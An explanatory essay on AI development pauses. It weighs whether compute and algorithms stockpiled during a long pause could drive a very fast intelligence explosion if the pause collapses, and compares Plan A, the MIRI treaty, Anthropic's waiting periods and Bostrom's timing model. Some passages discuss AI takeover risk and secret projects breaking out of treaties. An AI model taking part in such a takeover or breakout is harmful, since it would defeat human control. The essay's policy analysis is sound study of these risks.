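# If a long AI pause collapses: stored-up compute, rapid catch-up, and whether a shorter pause would be safer

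## What an AI pause stops and what keeps growing

An AI pause is a halt, or near-halt, on advancing the most capable AI systems. It can come from a law, a treaty or a company's own decision. Supporters want time to learn how to make powerful AI safe and to set up institutions that can govern it. But a ban on training new models does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas, and those chips and ideas would still be there when the ban ended.

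Suppose governments ban the training of stronger AI models in 2030. Chip factories keep running because businesses still want more of the AI that already exists, and the world's stock of AI chips grows fivefold each year. In 2033 the governments fall out and drop the ban within a week. Developers can now train on about a hundred times the hardware they had in 2030, and they can try three years' worth of new methods at full scale for the first time. They might make up the lost three years in a few months. After a shorter ban, they would have had less progress to make up and less hardware available for doing so.

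The growth rate in this example comes from a real proposal. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique by the research group Forethought, quotes the proposal's projection of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.7 of one is a factor of five, and three years of this growth multiply the stock by about 125, which Forethought rounds to 100.

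### Compute, algorithms and overhang

Developers get stronger AI from more compute and from better algorithms. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure the size of a training run, the long calculation that turns data into a working model, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability from the same number of operations, and the capability from a training run of fixed size rises quickly as these methods improve.

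Overhang is the capability gain that developers could make quickly if a restriction ended, because compute or known methods lie unused. Writers on AI use the word in several ways, and this sense is close to the one in *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. In the 2033 example, the hardware part is about two orders of magnitude. The part that comes from unused methods is harder to quantify. Under the proposal that Forethought criticises, companies would keep studying and publishing new algorithms, and an international body would forbid the ones it judged too dangerous. Anyone who broke the rules could then use all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately.

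A fast restart is more worrying than an ordinary technology boom because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. AI companies already use their models to write code and to tune the mathematics that runs on their chips. If AI systems did all of the research, each generation could build a better successor. Scher and colleagues think this loop might produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, within months or a few years. Spare compute would speed up the loop because companies could use it to train bigger models and run more AI researchers at once. Forethought estimates that the explosion would be about 25 times faster with the chips of 2033 than with those of 2030.

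### What a pause can stop

A ceiling on the size of training runs is the simplest kind of pause, and AI Impacts treats it as the central example of a policy that might create an overhang. Under such a ceiling, developers can still buy chips, run their existing models and study algorithms on a small scale, so nearly everything except the largest training runs keeps growing.

A ban on all research into AI capabilities goes further because it slows the build-up of methods, though factories still produce chips. A ban on chip production stops the hardware from growing, while researchers keep finding ways to do more with existing chips. Governments can combine these bans, but anything they leave out continues to build up.

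Some measures slow AI without building up the potential for rapid catch-up later. AI Impacts gives the examples of hindering the spread of research ideas and making compute more expensive. A rule against releasing new models, however, may barely slow development, because companies that learn mainly from training would keep learning how to build stronger systems in private.

### How a pause can end

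How a pause ends determines how quickly developers can use whatever has built up. In a staged restart, a regulator lets developers proceed in steps, for instance by raising the ceiling a little each year or by checking each larger training run for safety. AI Impacts prefers this to a ceiling that simply ends at some point.

Other endings are abrupt. A law can expire because the legislature fails to renew it, or end when a condition written into it is met. A government can repeal it after a change in public mood, or after a "Sputnik moment", a sudden fear that a rival has pulled ahead. A court can strike it down. A party to a treaty can also resume development in breach of the agreement, openly or in secret, which is called breakout. Collapse means any abrupt and unplanned end to a pause. An expiry date known for years is hardly unplanned, but it could have much the same effect if nobody has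 settled what comes next.

The history of arms control gives some reason to take the risk of collapse seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026.

A pause that leaves out some serious competitors is even more vulnerable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think another developer would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere. Either pause could end in a Sputnik moment long before its planned date.

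### Three paths after a restart

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what follows a restart and expects the truth to fall between them. In one, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, and developers catch up to it once the rules allow. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a four-year pause leaves AI permanently four years behind where it would have been without one.

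A little algebra covers both extremes and the middle. Let *C*(*t*) be the capability that developers would have reached at time *t* without any pause, let the pause last *p* years, and let *f* be the share of the lost ground that they recover. Once they have finished catching up, capability stands at *C*(*t* − (1 − *f*)*p*). Take a pause of four years, and suppose that whatever catching up happens takes six months:

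| Path | *f* | Delay that remains | Progress in the first six months | Pace compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return to the old trend | 1 | none | 4.5 years' worth | 9 times |
| Partial return | 0.5 | 2 years | 2.5 years' worth | 5 times |
| Old rate, delay kept | 0 | 4 years | half a year's worth | the same |

The figures are only an illustration, and a slower recovery would make the rise less steep. They show a catch-up surge, which is a period after a restart in which capabilities rise faster than they would have at the same level without a pause. Even a full catch-up would take AI no further than it would have got by that date without the pause. The fear is that capabilities would rise so fast that people would have little time to notice trouble.

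Nobody knows the value of *f*. AI Impacts tentatively expects less than a full return, because developers learn by doing and a very large training run goes better after practice on a somewhat smaller one. A company that pauses alone can win back its place if *f* is close to 1, but gives up its lead if *f* is close to 0.

The worry about a collapsed pause applies only if the pause ends suddenly and substantial catch-up follows. AI Impacts points out that the size of the overhang doesn't matter if a restriction holds and nobody can evade it. A staged restart can release the overhang gradually. If progress can only resume at its old rate, an overnight repeal shortens the planned delay but causes no surge.

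### The proposals now in play

Current proposals run from two weeks to several decades. The shortest come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September, its chief executive, Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

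Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would instead wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the main purpose was to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the work on its alignment, which means getting it to pursue the aims its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

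A six-week delay in pretraining need not set AI progress back by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of Anthropic's pretraining delay and its 14-day wait using a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The pretraining delay set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and longer pauses have the same problem on a larger scale. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the run-up to superhuman AI, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei would like the law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about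 two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

The argument about collapse is weak for waiting periods this short. Even if the stock of chips grew fivefold a year, it would grow by about 6 percent in 14 days, 20 percent in six weeks and 50 percent in 90 days. A waiting period also ends on a date that the company knows in advance.

A cap on research compute would slow capabilities research but leave the chips with the same companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 AI companies put no more than 15 percent of their compute into capabilities research, with the rest going to uses such as serving customers and safety work. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example company, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute before any cap, so a similar company could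 more than quadruple its research compute after a repeal just by reassigning machines. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

One candidate for that is Plan A, the proposal that Forethought criticised. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents it as a year-by-year scenario, intended as a recommendation and not a prediction. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world then stops new training runs while negotiators work out the terms, and training resumes under rules that oblige the leading companies to publish their algorithms. From the early 2030s, in Alexander's account, the two governments together raise a shared ceiling on capabilities, mainly by hardware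 scaling, which means adding compute while restricting new algorithms. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at about the level of the best human experts, and set those AI systems to work on alignment. The intelligence explosion goes ahead in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their announcement of the scenario, *AI 2040*, that without the agreement superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

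By those dates the second pause lasts about five years, although Alexander at one point gives the work on alignment about ten. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers. Meanwhile, the stock of chips grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, on Forethought's reading. Kokotajlo acknowledged in the interview that if the deal broke down, the race would resume with one or even two orders of magnitude more compute than before.

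Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty with the longest pause currently proposed. It would limit training runs, dangerous research and the use of chips to postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, "potentially decades", while leaving today's AI available. The AI Futures Project calls this approach Plan S. The S stands for "Shut It All Down", according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

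Plan A and Plan S both last long enough for a collapse to matter. Far more hardware builds up under Plan A, but Plan S requires governments to maintain a pause for longer. Plan A expects that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly break down into another race within a decade or so. It favors starting Plan S as a halt of several years, with a plan for resuming agreed before anyone starts again.

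## The case that a collapsed long pause is worse than a short one

Critics of long pauses argue that a sudden restart becomes more dangerous the longer the halt before it has lasted. If they are right, governments that doubt they can keep a pause going might do better to choose a short one. The argument has five steps:

1. During a pause, chips, data centres and research ideas keep accumulating.
2. The pause ends suddenly.
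3. Developers can put the accumulated chips and ideas to use quickly.
4. Faster progress leaves people less time to detect failures in AI systems and correct them.
5. So, past some length, further delay adds more danger than it removes.

The four premises don't establish the conclusion because they leave out the safety work that researchers could do during a longer pause. An extra year of delay does net harm only if that year's safety work removes less risk than the extra chips and methods add.

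A long pause might also hold. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's writers see a roughly 48 percent chance of their agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Serious impairment could mean slow decay, so an abrupt end is presumably less likely than that, but a government choosing a ten-year pause would still be taking a large risk of collapse.

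### The argument in 2023

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett both made versions of this argument in 2023. Belrose expected any realistic pause to exempt hardware, because consumers and businesses use the same chips for many other purposes. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

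Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability. Engineers seldom get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they test it and fix the faults they find. AI developers can work this way as long as each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and they can use older, well-tested AI systems to help check the new one. After a large jump, the new system might be much smarter than its developers and all the AI systems they trust, and the developers might have no chance to correct it.

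Belrose thought a gradual restart would help only in part. Even if regulators phased out a ceiling over several years, the amount of hardware developers could legally use would grow faster during those years than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, which would put pressure on the others to lift it quickly, and the timing might become a partisan dispute that had little to do with the state of safety research.

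Another reason Belrose expected a pause to add little safety was that researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Before 2020 they had nothing resembling a general AI system to study, and Belrose thought their mostly theoretical work from those years had achieved very little. This objection is weaker now because a pause that began today would leave researchers with far more capable models to study.

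Barnett argued that the longer an AI pause lasted, the bigger the jump in capabilities would be when developers could use all their compute for training. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Temporary bans can last much longer than planned. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out.

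He also wrote that extra time for safety research and policy would be valuable, but that each additional year would probably bring less benefit than the one before, while the downsides might keep growing. He was undecided about brief pauses and opposed indefinite ones. However, people could see the jump coming, so they might keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly. The surge would then never happen, and the pause would become an unintended, near-permanent ban.

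### Forethought's calculation

Plan A is a detailed proposal that critics could examine, and its numbers are much larger than Belrose's. Belrose's 16-fold improvement over ten years counted only the extra compute the same money could buy, while Plan A's 10,000-fold growth by 2040 is in the world's total AI compute, which also grows because companies spend more and build more factories.

Forethought compares Plan A to a city that halts an approaching fire at its gates, then builds huge structures of dry tinder to study and guide the fire. The compute is supposed to make AI safer, and may well do so while the agreement lasts. But if the agreement collapses, the same compute feeds the intelligence explosion that the agreement was meant to prevent.

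The calculation starts from Plan A's growth in compute, about two orders of magnitude by 2033. One more year at the same rate and six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year add roughly another two by 2040. Forethought then uses an estimate from Plan A's writers that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would therefore make the explosion 5² = 25 times faster in 2033, and four would make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040.

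The table applies this formula to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 levels of compute. Forethought gives the results for 2033 and 2040, rounding 625 to 600. The results for 2031 and 2032 follow from the same growth rate.

| Year in which the pause collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 times | 3 times | 4 months |
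| 2032 | 25 times | 9.5 times | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

On these figures, the length of a pause matters most in the first few years. A collapse after one year leaves people about four months to respond, while a collapse after three years leaves them two weeks. Compute grows more slowly from 2034, so an extra year makes less difference. Going from nine years to ten shortens the explosion from about 19 hours to 14, and nobody could do much in either time. Someone who accepts the calculation therefore has a good reason to prefer a one-year pause to a three-year one, but hardly any to prefer nine years to ten.

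The results for 2040 are sensitive to the inputs. Plan A gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the later period, which produces an explosion lasting between five hours and a day and a half. The fivefold estimate is also uncertain. If ten times the compute made the explosion only three times faster, a year-long explosion would shrink to about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. That would still be very fast, so the argument does not depend on the exact ratio.

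The argument depends on compute speeding up nearly every part of the research. A commenter on Forethought's critique pointed out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips will not give it to them on the first day. To fit a year of progress into one day, developers would need to get around almost every such delay at once, with no time to check that the workarounds succeeded. This makes the figure for 2040 hard to believe, and even two weeks allows only a couple of week-long experiments in sequence.

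The calculation also doesn't measure how much danger the extra speed creates. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, questions whether speed is a major cause of risk, since the outcome also depends on how well researchers understand alignment when the explosion starts. The review adds that people and AI systems would have some influence over the pace, so an explosion doesn't have to run as fast as the hardware allows.

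### Unused algorithms, more developers and stronger rivals

Forethought's speed figures cover only compute. They leave out the published but banned algorithms, which would give developers a further boost after a collapse.

Plan A accepts this risk so that outsiders can check what the companies are doing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, estimates how much this openness would help secret projects. If companies published nearly all their training code and algorithms, about 38 percent of total capabilities progress would leak in a form that such projects could use. If governments instead barred the auditors and researchers who see the algorithms from almost all outside contact, about 7 percent would leak, but the public would learn practically nothing relevant to safety decisions.

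Published algorithms and plentiful chips also increase the number of developers who could set off a very fast explosion. Forethought expects a growing number of companies and countries to gain this ability during the 2030s. As the world's compute grows, even a small share of it becomes dangerous. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate that a competently run secret project in China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. That share would equal half of the world's 2030 compute in 2033, and fifty times the 2030 total by 2040.

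A short pause would leave fewer developers in this position. If it collapsed, governments trying to restore it would need to bring only a handful of companies back under control. After ten years of Plan A, they might have to deal with dozens of companies in many countries, some of which might have had no advanced AI industry when the pause began.

Among the large powers, China would gain the most. According to Forethought's account of Plan A, the United States holds 80 percent of the world's compute before the agreement, China 8 percent and all other countries 12 percent. In 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent. America's compute advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one, and the publication rules eliminate most of its lead in algorithms. Because China has the stronger industrial base, Forethought fears that it could win a race that began under these conditions,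 which could lead to a single dictator ruling the world.

Plan A's answer is to let each power destroy the other's data centres if the agreement fails, but Forethought doubts governments would do this. Even if they did, China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips. Forethought still calls the objection far from decisive, because it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

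Readers who do not mind which country leads have a different reason to worry about a close race. A long lead lets a developer stop for a few months to fix a problem without losing its place. If a long pause brings the competitors level and then collapses, no developer will have such a lead, and any that stops to work on safety may fall behind.

### How much depends on the risk without a pause

Forethought says the strength of its argument depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a pause. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and has a 99 percent chance of causing human extinction, making it 100 times faster can raise that risk by at most one percentage point. For someone this pessimistic, a long pause would help a great deal if it held and add almost no risk if it collapsed.

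Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is 10 percent, because a shortage of compute would prevent AI systems from improving each other very quickly. A pause that lets compute pile up would remove the shortage. The collapse of that pause could then cause a fast intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened, raising the risk by as much as 90 percentage points.

Suppose a long pause has an even chance of collapsing, and removes all risk of extinction if it holds. If the risk without a pause is 10 percent, the long pause is worse than no pause when the risk after a collapse exceeds 20 percent. If the risk without a pause is 50 percent or more, even certain extinction after a collapse would not make the long pause worse than none. It could still be worse than a short pause. If a short pause reliably cut the risk from 50 percent to 30 percent, the long pause would be worse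 if the risk after a collapse exceeded 60 percent.

Plan A is closer to the pessimistic end. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives the world a 20 percent chance of a great future with no slowdown, 50 percent with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95 percent with a well-executed Plan A. These are personal guesses, and the 95 percent figure assumes that the plan goes as intended. If the agreement had an even chance of breaking down and every breakdown ended badly, the chance of a great future would still be about 48 percent, more than twice as high as with no slowdown. A short pause would have to beat that to be the better choice.

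The same co-author still concedes much of the critics' case. If the agreement broke down and the race resumed, the added compute "could easily lead to more risk than if no slowdown had happened". A slowdown that starts too early or that governments run badly can also do net harm by using up political support and the leaders' head start while chips accumulate. On this view, length is a poor measure of a slowdown's value, because five years of studying the relevant kind of AI with help from capable AI systems could reduce the risk of a takeover far more than ten years spent at a low level of capability.

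### A brief pause late in development

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is overhang, and Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to living with weaker AI. In the most extreme case, the pause would last until consumer hardware could run a dangerous model, which no government could then control.

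Several of the other dangers also come from the pause failing to stop all AI development. Development could move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative states or secret projects. If the rules exempted national security, it could move into the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A pause that came too early might seem pointless, and people might then refuse another when they needed it. Enforcement could require a powerful system of control that pushed governments towards totalitarianism. A recession could make countries more inclined to fight over what they had.

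The campaign for a pause could also do damage by radicalising some supporters, provoking AI companies to close ranks, or drawing rival governments' attention to the strategic value of AI. And a pause could fail by lasting too long, if a brief moratorium became a permanent ban and the world never received the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so his list does not show how large a danger overhang is compared with the others.

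Bostrom's preferred timing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and then be ready to pause briefly before scaling it up and releasing it widely. At that point, safety researchers could examine the actual system, run it in confinement and use it to speed up their own work, instead of having to guess what the decisive systems will look like. Bostrom expects safety to improve rapidly at first, then much more slowly once researchers have solved the easier problems.

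In one version of his model, AGI is available immediately. Safety work then reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to about 35 percent within four months and to 26 percent after 1.3 years. Five more years of waiting lower it only to about 20 percent.

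The best length for the pause depends on the starting risk. In its tables for this version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once if the risk is 1 percent, and waiting 3.6 months if it is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. In other versions, safety research has already progressed for five to twenty years before AGI arrives, and the recommended pauses are mostly shorter.

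Pauses of this length would leave little time for chips to accumulate. Even at Plan A's early growth rate, compute would grow about eightfold in 1.3 years, compared with a hundredfold in three. Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone, using up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator or treaty and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he notes that only a shorter one is possible when competition is close. If American and Chinese projects were level, their governments could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle.

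Bostrom's model does not include overhang, however, so it cannot show that stored-up compute is a good reason to keep a pause short. Short pauses do better in the model mainly because people die of disease and old age while they wait for the medical advances superintelligence might bring, and because later benefits count for less. When Bostrom assumes that deaths from ordinary causes fall to a very low level once AGI is available, the best pause for a starting risk of 80 percent grows from 6.3 years to 18. The model also counts only people alive today. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct, would probably accept a longer wait.

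A late pause keeps the stockpile of chips small, but it starts when developers already have systems that might be able to set off an intelligence explosion. If such a pause collapsed after a month, developers would have few extra chips, but they might not need any to set one off.

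## The case that the time gained outweighs the surge

Defenders of long pauses reply that critics pay too little attention to the years before the restart. If dangerous AI would have arrived in 2030 and a pause holds until 2033 before collapsing, people still gain three years. They can also use those years to make the restart safer. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that a critic treats a pause as another chance at the same set of possible futures, when its purpose is to improve the odds of a good one.

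How much time a pause gains depends on when dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a three-year pause ends and developers return to the old trend at once. If dangerous AI would have arrived after one year, it now arrives after three, a gain of two years. If it would have arrived after five years, it still does, but if developers recover only half of the lost ground, it arrives after six and a half. So a pause gains time even with full catch-up if dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, but otherwise only if catch-up is incomplete.

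### Why developers might not catch up at once

The second part of the defence is that a pause also slows the growth of whatever developers would use to catch up. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this in detail. Its author wrote it in August 2023 and still broadly agreed with it when publishing it later.

The author first separates the claim that overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks from the stronger claim that it makes a pause worse than nothing. The stronger claim needs two premises. The first is that researchers make most of their progress on alignment by studying models close to superhuman level. The second is that the rebound is so fast that, when AI reaches any given level, researchers know less about alignment than they would have without the pause. The author sets the first premise aside and disputes the second. A pause directly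 provides more time, while overhang is a side effect. Side effects sometimes outweigh direct effects, but the author thinks critics should have to show that this one does.

The post compares a steady path, on which AI gains one point of capability in each of ten periods, with a paused path, on which it gains nothing for nine periods and ten points in the last. Researchers might prefer the steady path because it gives them more time with stronger models. That preference assumes that AI becomes dangerous at ten points, not at seven or two. If the danger begins at two points, the steady path reaches it in the second period and the paused path only in the tenth. The preference also assumes that developers would recover all ten points at once after a pause, and that lessons from safe models still apply to dangerous ones.

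The author doubts that developers would recover all the lost ground. AI progress needs chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as software for large training jobs and skilled teams. A pause would reduce demand for all of these, so companies would invest less in chip design, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work also has to happen in a fixed order, so part of the overhang might take nearly as long to use up after a pause as it would have taken without one. AI Impacts adds that AI progress leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and speed up research. A pause would weaken these effects.

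The last step concerns the period just before superintelligence, when researchers would learn the most from models. People who value this period highly often expect it to last only a couple of years anyway. After a restart, researchers would lose much of this period only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the author thinks is unlikely.

Suppose the final period would last 24 months without a pause, but only six after a five-year pause. Researchers would lose 18 months with the most informative models and gain 60 months with weaker ones. They would come out ahead if a month with the weaker models taught them more than 30 percent as much as a month near the end. Forethought's figures for 2033, in which a three-year pause shrinks a one-year explosion to two weeks, give a similar threshold of about 32 percent. A pause can therefore increase safety research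 overall, even if a very fast surge follows. However, this comparison leaves out tests that researchers can run only on the final systems, and the fortieth month with the same models would probably teach them less than the first.

### The objection that a narrow ban leaves most of the overhang

Several commenters on the post rejected its assumption about demand. One calculated what might build up during a three-year ban on large training runs. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would release three new generations of hardware, each four times better than the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. Better algorithms would multiply this by at least another 64. If companies also doubled their spending on the largest training run each year, the total increase would be about 32,000-fold.

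The hardware figure is too high, because Nvidia has usually taken about two years per generation. At that pace, three years would bring an eightfold improvement, and the total would be about 4,000, which is still an enormous jump.

The author replied that the calculation ignored the main argument, which was that all these inputs depend on what AI companies want to buy. Chips were scarce in 2023 even though AI was booming, which the author took to show that manufacturers were cautious about expanding. They would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers stopped training new models. The author also found it implausible that companies would keep raising their budgets through a ten-year pause.

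The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games, and that people would keep buying chips to run existing models. Physical limits on how fast companies can build factories could explain the shortage just as well. Another commenter thought a pause would discourage people from entering the field only if it had lasted five years or more and the world expected it to continue. Existing commitments would also keep hardware research going for the first few years.

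Another commenter thought the disagreement depended on what governments would ban. The post's reasoning would hold if they stopped nearly all AI research, because only hardware would then improve much. But about 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain if they stopped only the largest training runs, which this commenter considered the only realistic ban.

For a narrow ban, the commenters have the better argument. Plan A already assumes strong demand without an unrestricted race when it projects that the stock of chips would grow fivefold a year. The 2023 chip shortage is also weak evidence against a surge, because a pause would relieve a shortage if factories kept producing chips throughout. The post's argument works better for a broad treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The time gained before the restart is a benefit under either agreement.

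### What would survive a collapse

The defence also relies on what people produce during a pause, including the safety research and policy work that even Barnett valued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. This work makes a collapse less dangerous only if its results outlast the pause.

Published research would best survive the collapse of a pause, because repealing a law does not delete papers, safety tests or software for examining models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, notes in a 2026 essay that the state of technical research rarely gets worse over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that makes every later and stronger AI system less dangerous.

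Research that outlasts a pause may still not be useful, though. According to Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has admitted that its pre-2020 work failed. If developers restarted with algorithms that nobody had been allowed to try at full scale, some methods developed during the pause might not work on the new systems.

Trained evaluators would keep their skills after the pause ended, but they might lose their jobs once governments no longer needed them to enforce it. AI companies could then hire them. Some would go on testing models for safety, and others might help their new employers race to build more capable AI.

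Inspectors could lose their legal powers if the agreement collapsed. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body carries out the inspections, but an Executive Council approves inspections of suspected violations and sets the budget. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. If one of them left, the inspectors would lose access to that country's data centres and perhaps much of their funding. They would still have records of where the chips were, but these would soon be out of date.

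The history of arms control suggests that a treaty with many members is more likely to survive a departure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how earlier treaties ended or lost members. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002 and left Russia without a partner. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and no other country followed when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A broad AI treaty might therefore keep its inspectors after one departure. If the United States or China left, however, the inspectors would lose access to some of the world's most important AI projects.

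Withdrawal clauses can keep an agreement in force a little longer by requiring notice. The START treaty of 1991 required six months, and its successor New START required three. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice period would give other members some time to respond. But governments sometimes stop taking part in a treaty without formally withdrawing, as Russia did when it suspended New START.

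Licensing rules could outlast a pause treaty if they had a separate legal basis. The end of the treaty would not automatically repeal a national law that requires companies to prove their systems safe. A government that feared losing a race might still weaken the law or stop enforcing it. Even then, officials would have a tested text to bring back. New START, signed in 2010, reused the rules on withdrawal and renewal from the 1991 START I treaty, with only a few changes to the time limits.

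Whether public understanding survived would depend on why the pause ended. If a court struck down the law on a technicality, voters might still support a pause and the legislature could pass it again. If the pause ended in a panic about a rival's progress, many of the same voters might want their own country to go faster. Bostrom allows that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good by increasing funding for safety research or making the world prepare more seriously for AGI.

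A collapse would therefore leave careful developers better prepared than they were before the pause, but governments might have little power over careless ones.

### Approval at each level of capability

Carlsmith would prefer a system of restraint that continues to apply as AI improves, whereas much of the argument about collapse assumes a single long halt that either holds or fails. He thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as a dam that holds back the race until it breaks. Under the system he prefers, developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, much as some AI companies already promise in their own policies. Regulators could change the standard as circumstances changed, for example if illegal projects were catching up.

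Approving larger training runs in stages can lead to a smaller surge than a complete halt would if the rules collapse. If the stock of chips grows fivefold a year and regulators let the largest training run grow threefold a year, then after three years the stock has grown 125-fold and the permitted run 27-fold. A sudden repeal would then allow a jump of less than fivefold, compared with 125-fold after a complete halt. This advantage disappears if no developer can meet the standard for approval, because the system then becomes a long halt in practice.

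Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about running such a scheme within one country. A company would give a regulator evidence that its next AI system was safe, and the regulator would keep the company's methods secret. Aircraft makers and drug companies already need approval from regulators who do not compete with them.

This is much harder between rival countries. An international body might need to see the algorithms behind an American system to judge whether it is safe. American officials would expect the body's Chinese staff to leak them, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about American staff. Leaked algorithms would help secret projects and shorten the time during which restraint could work.

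The standard is also hard to write. Bostrom thinks a rule that permits AGI once it meets safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough. Finke would give governments time to work them out by limiting the size of training runs for five years, while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end the agreement. Ending it without agreed conditions would allow the sudden restart that critics fear.

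### Why a few years might be enough

Carlsmith doubts that governments could maintain a pause for decades, mainly because research on algorithms is hard to monitor. He cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer made no progress, a secret project with a tenth of its compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might be slower during a pause, although AI researchers could also speed it up.

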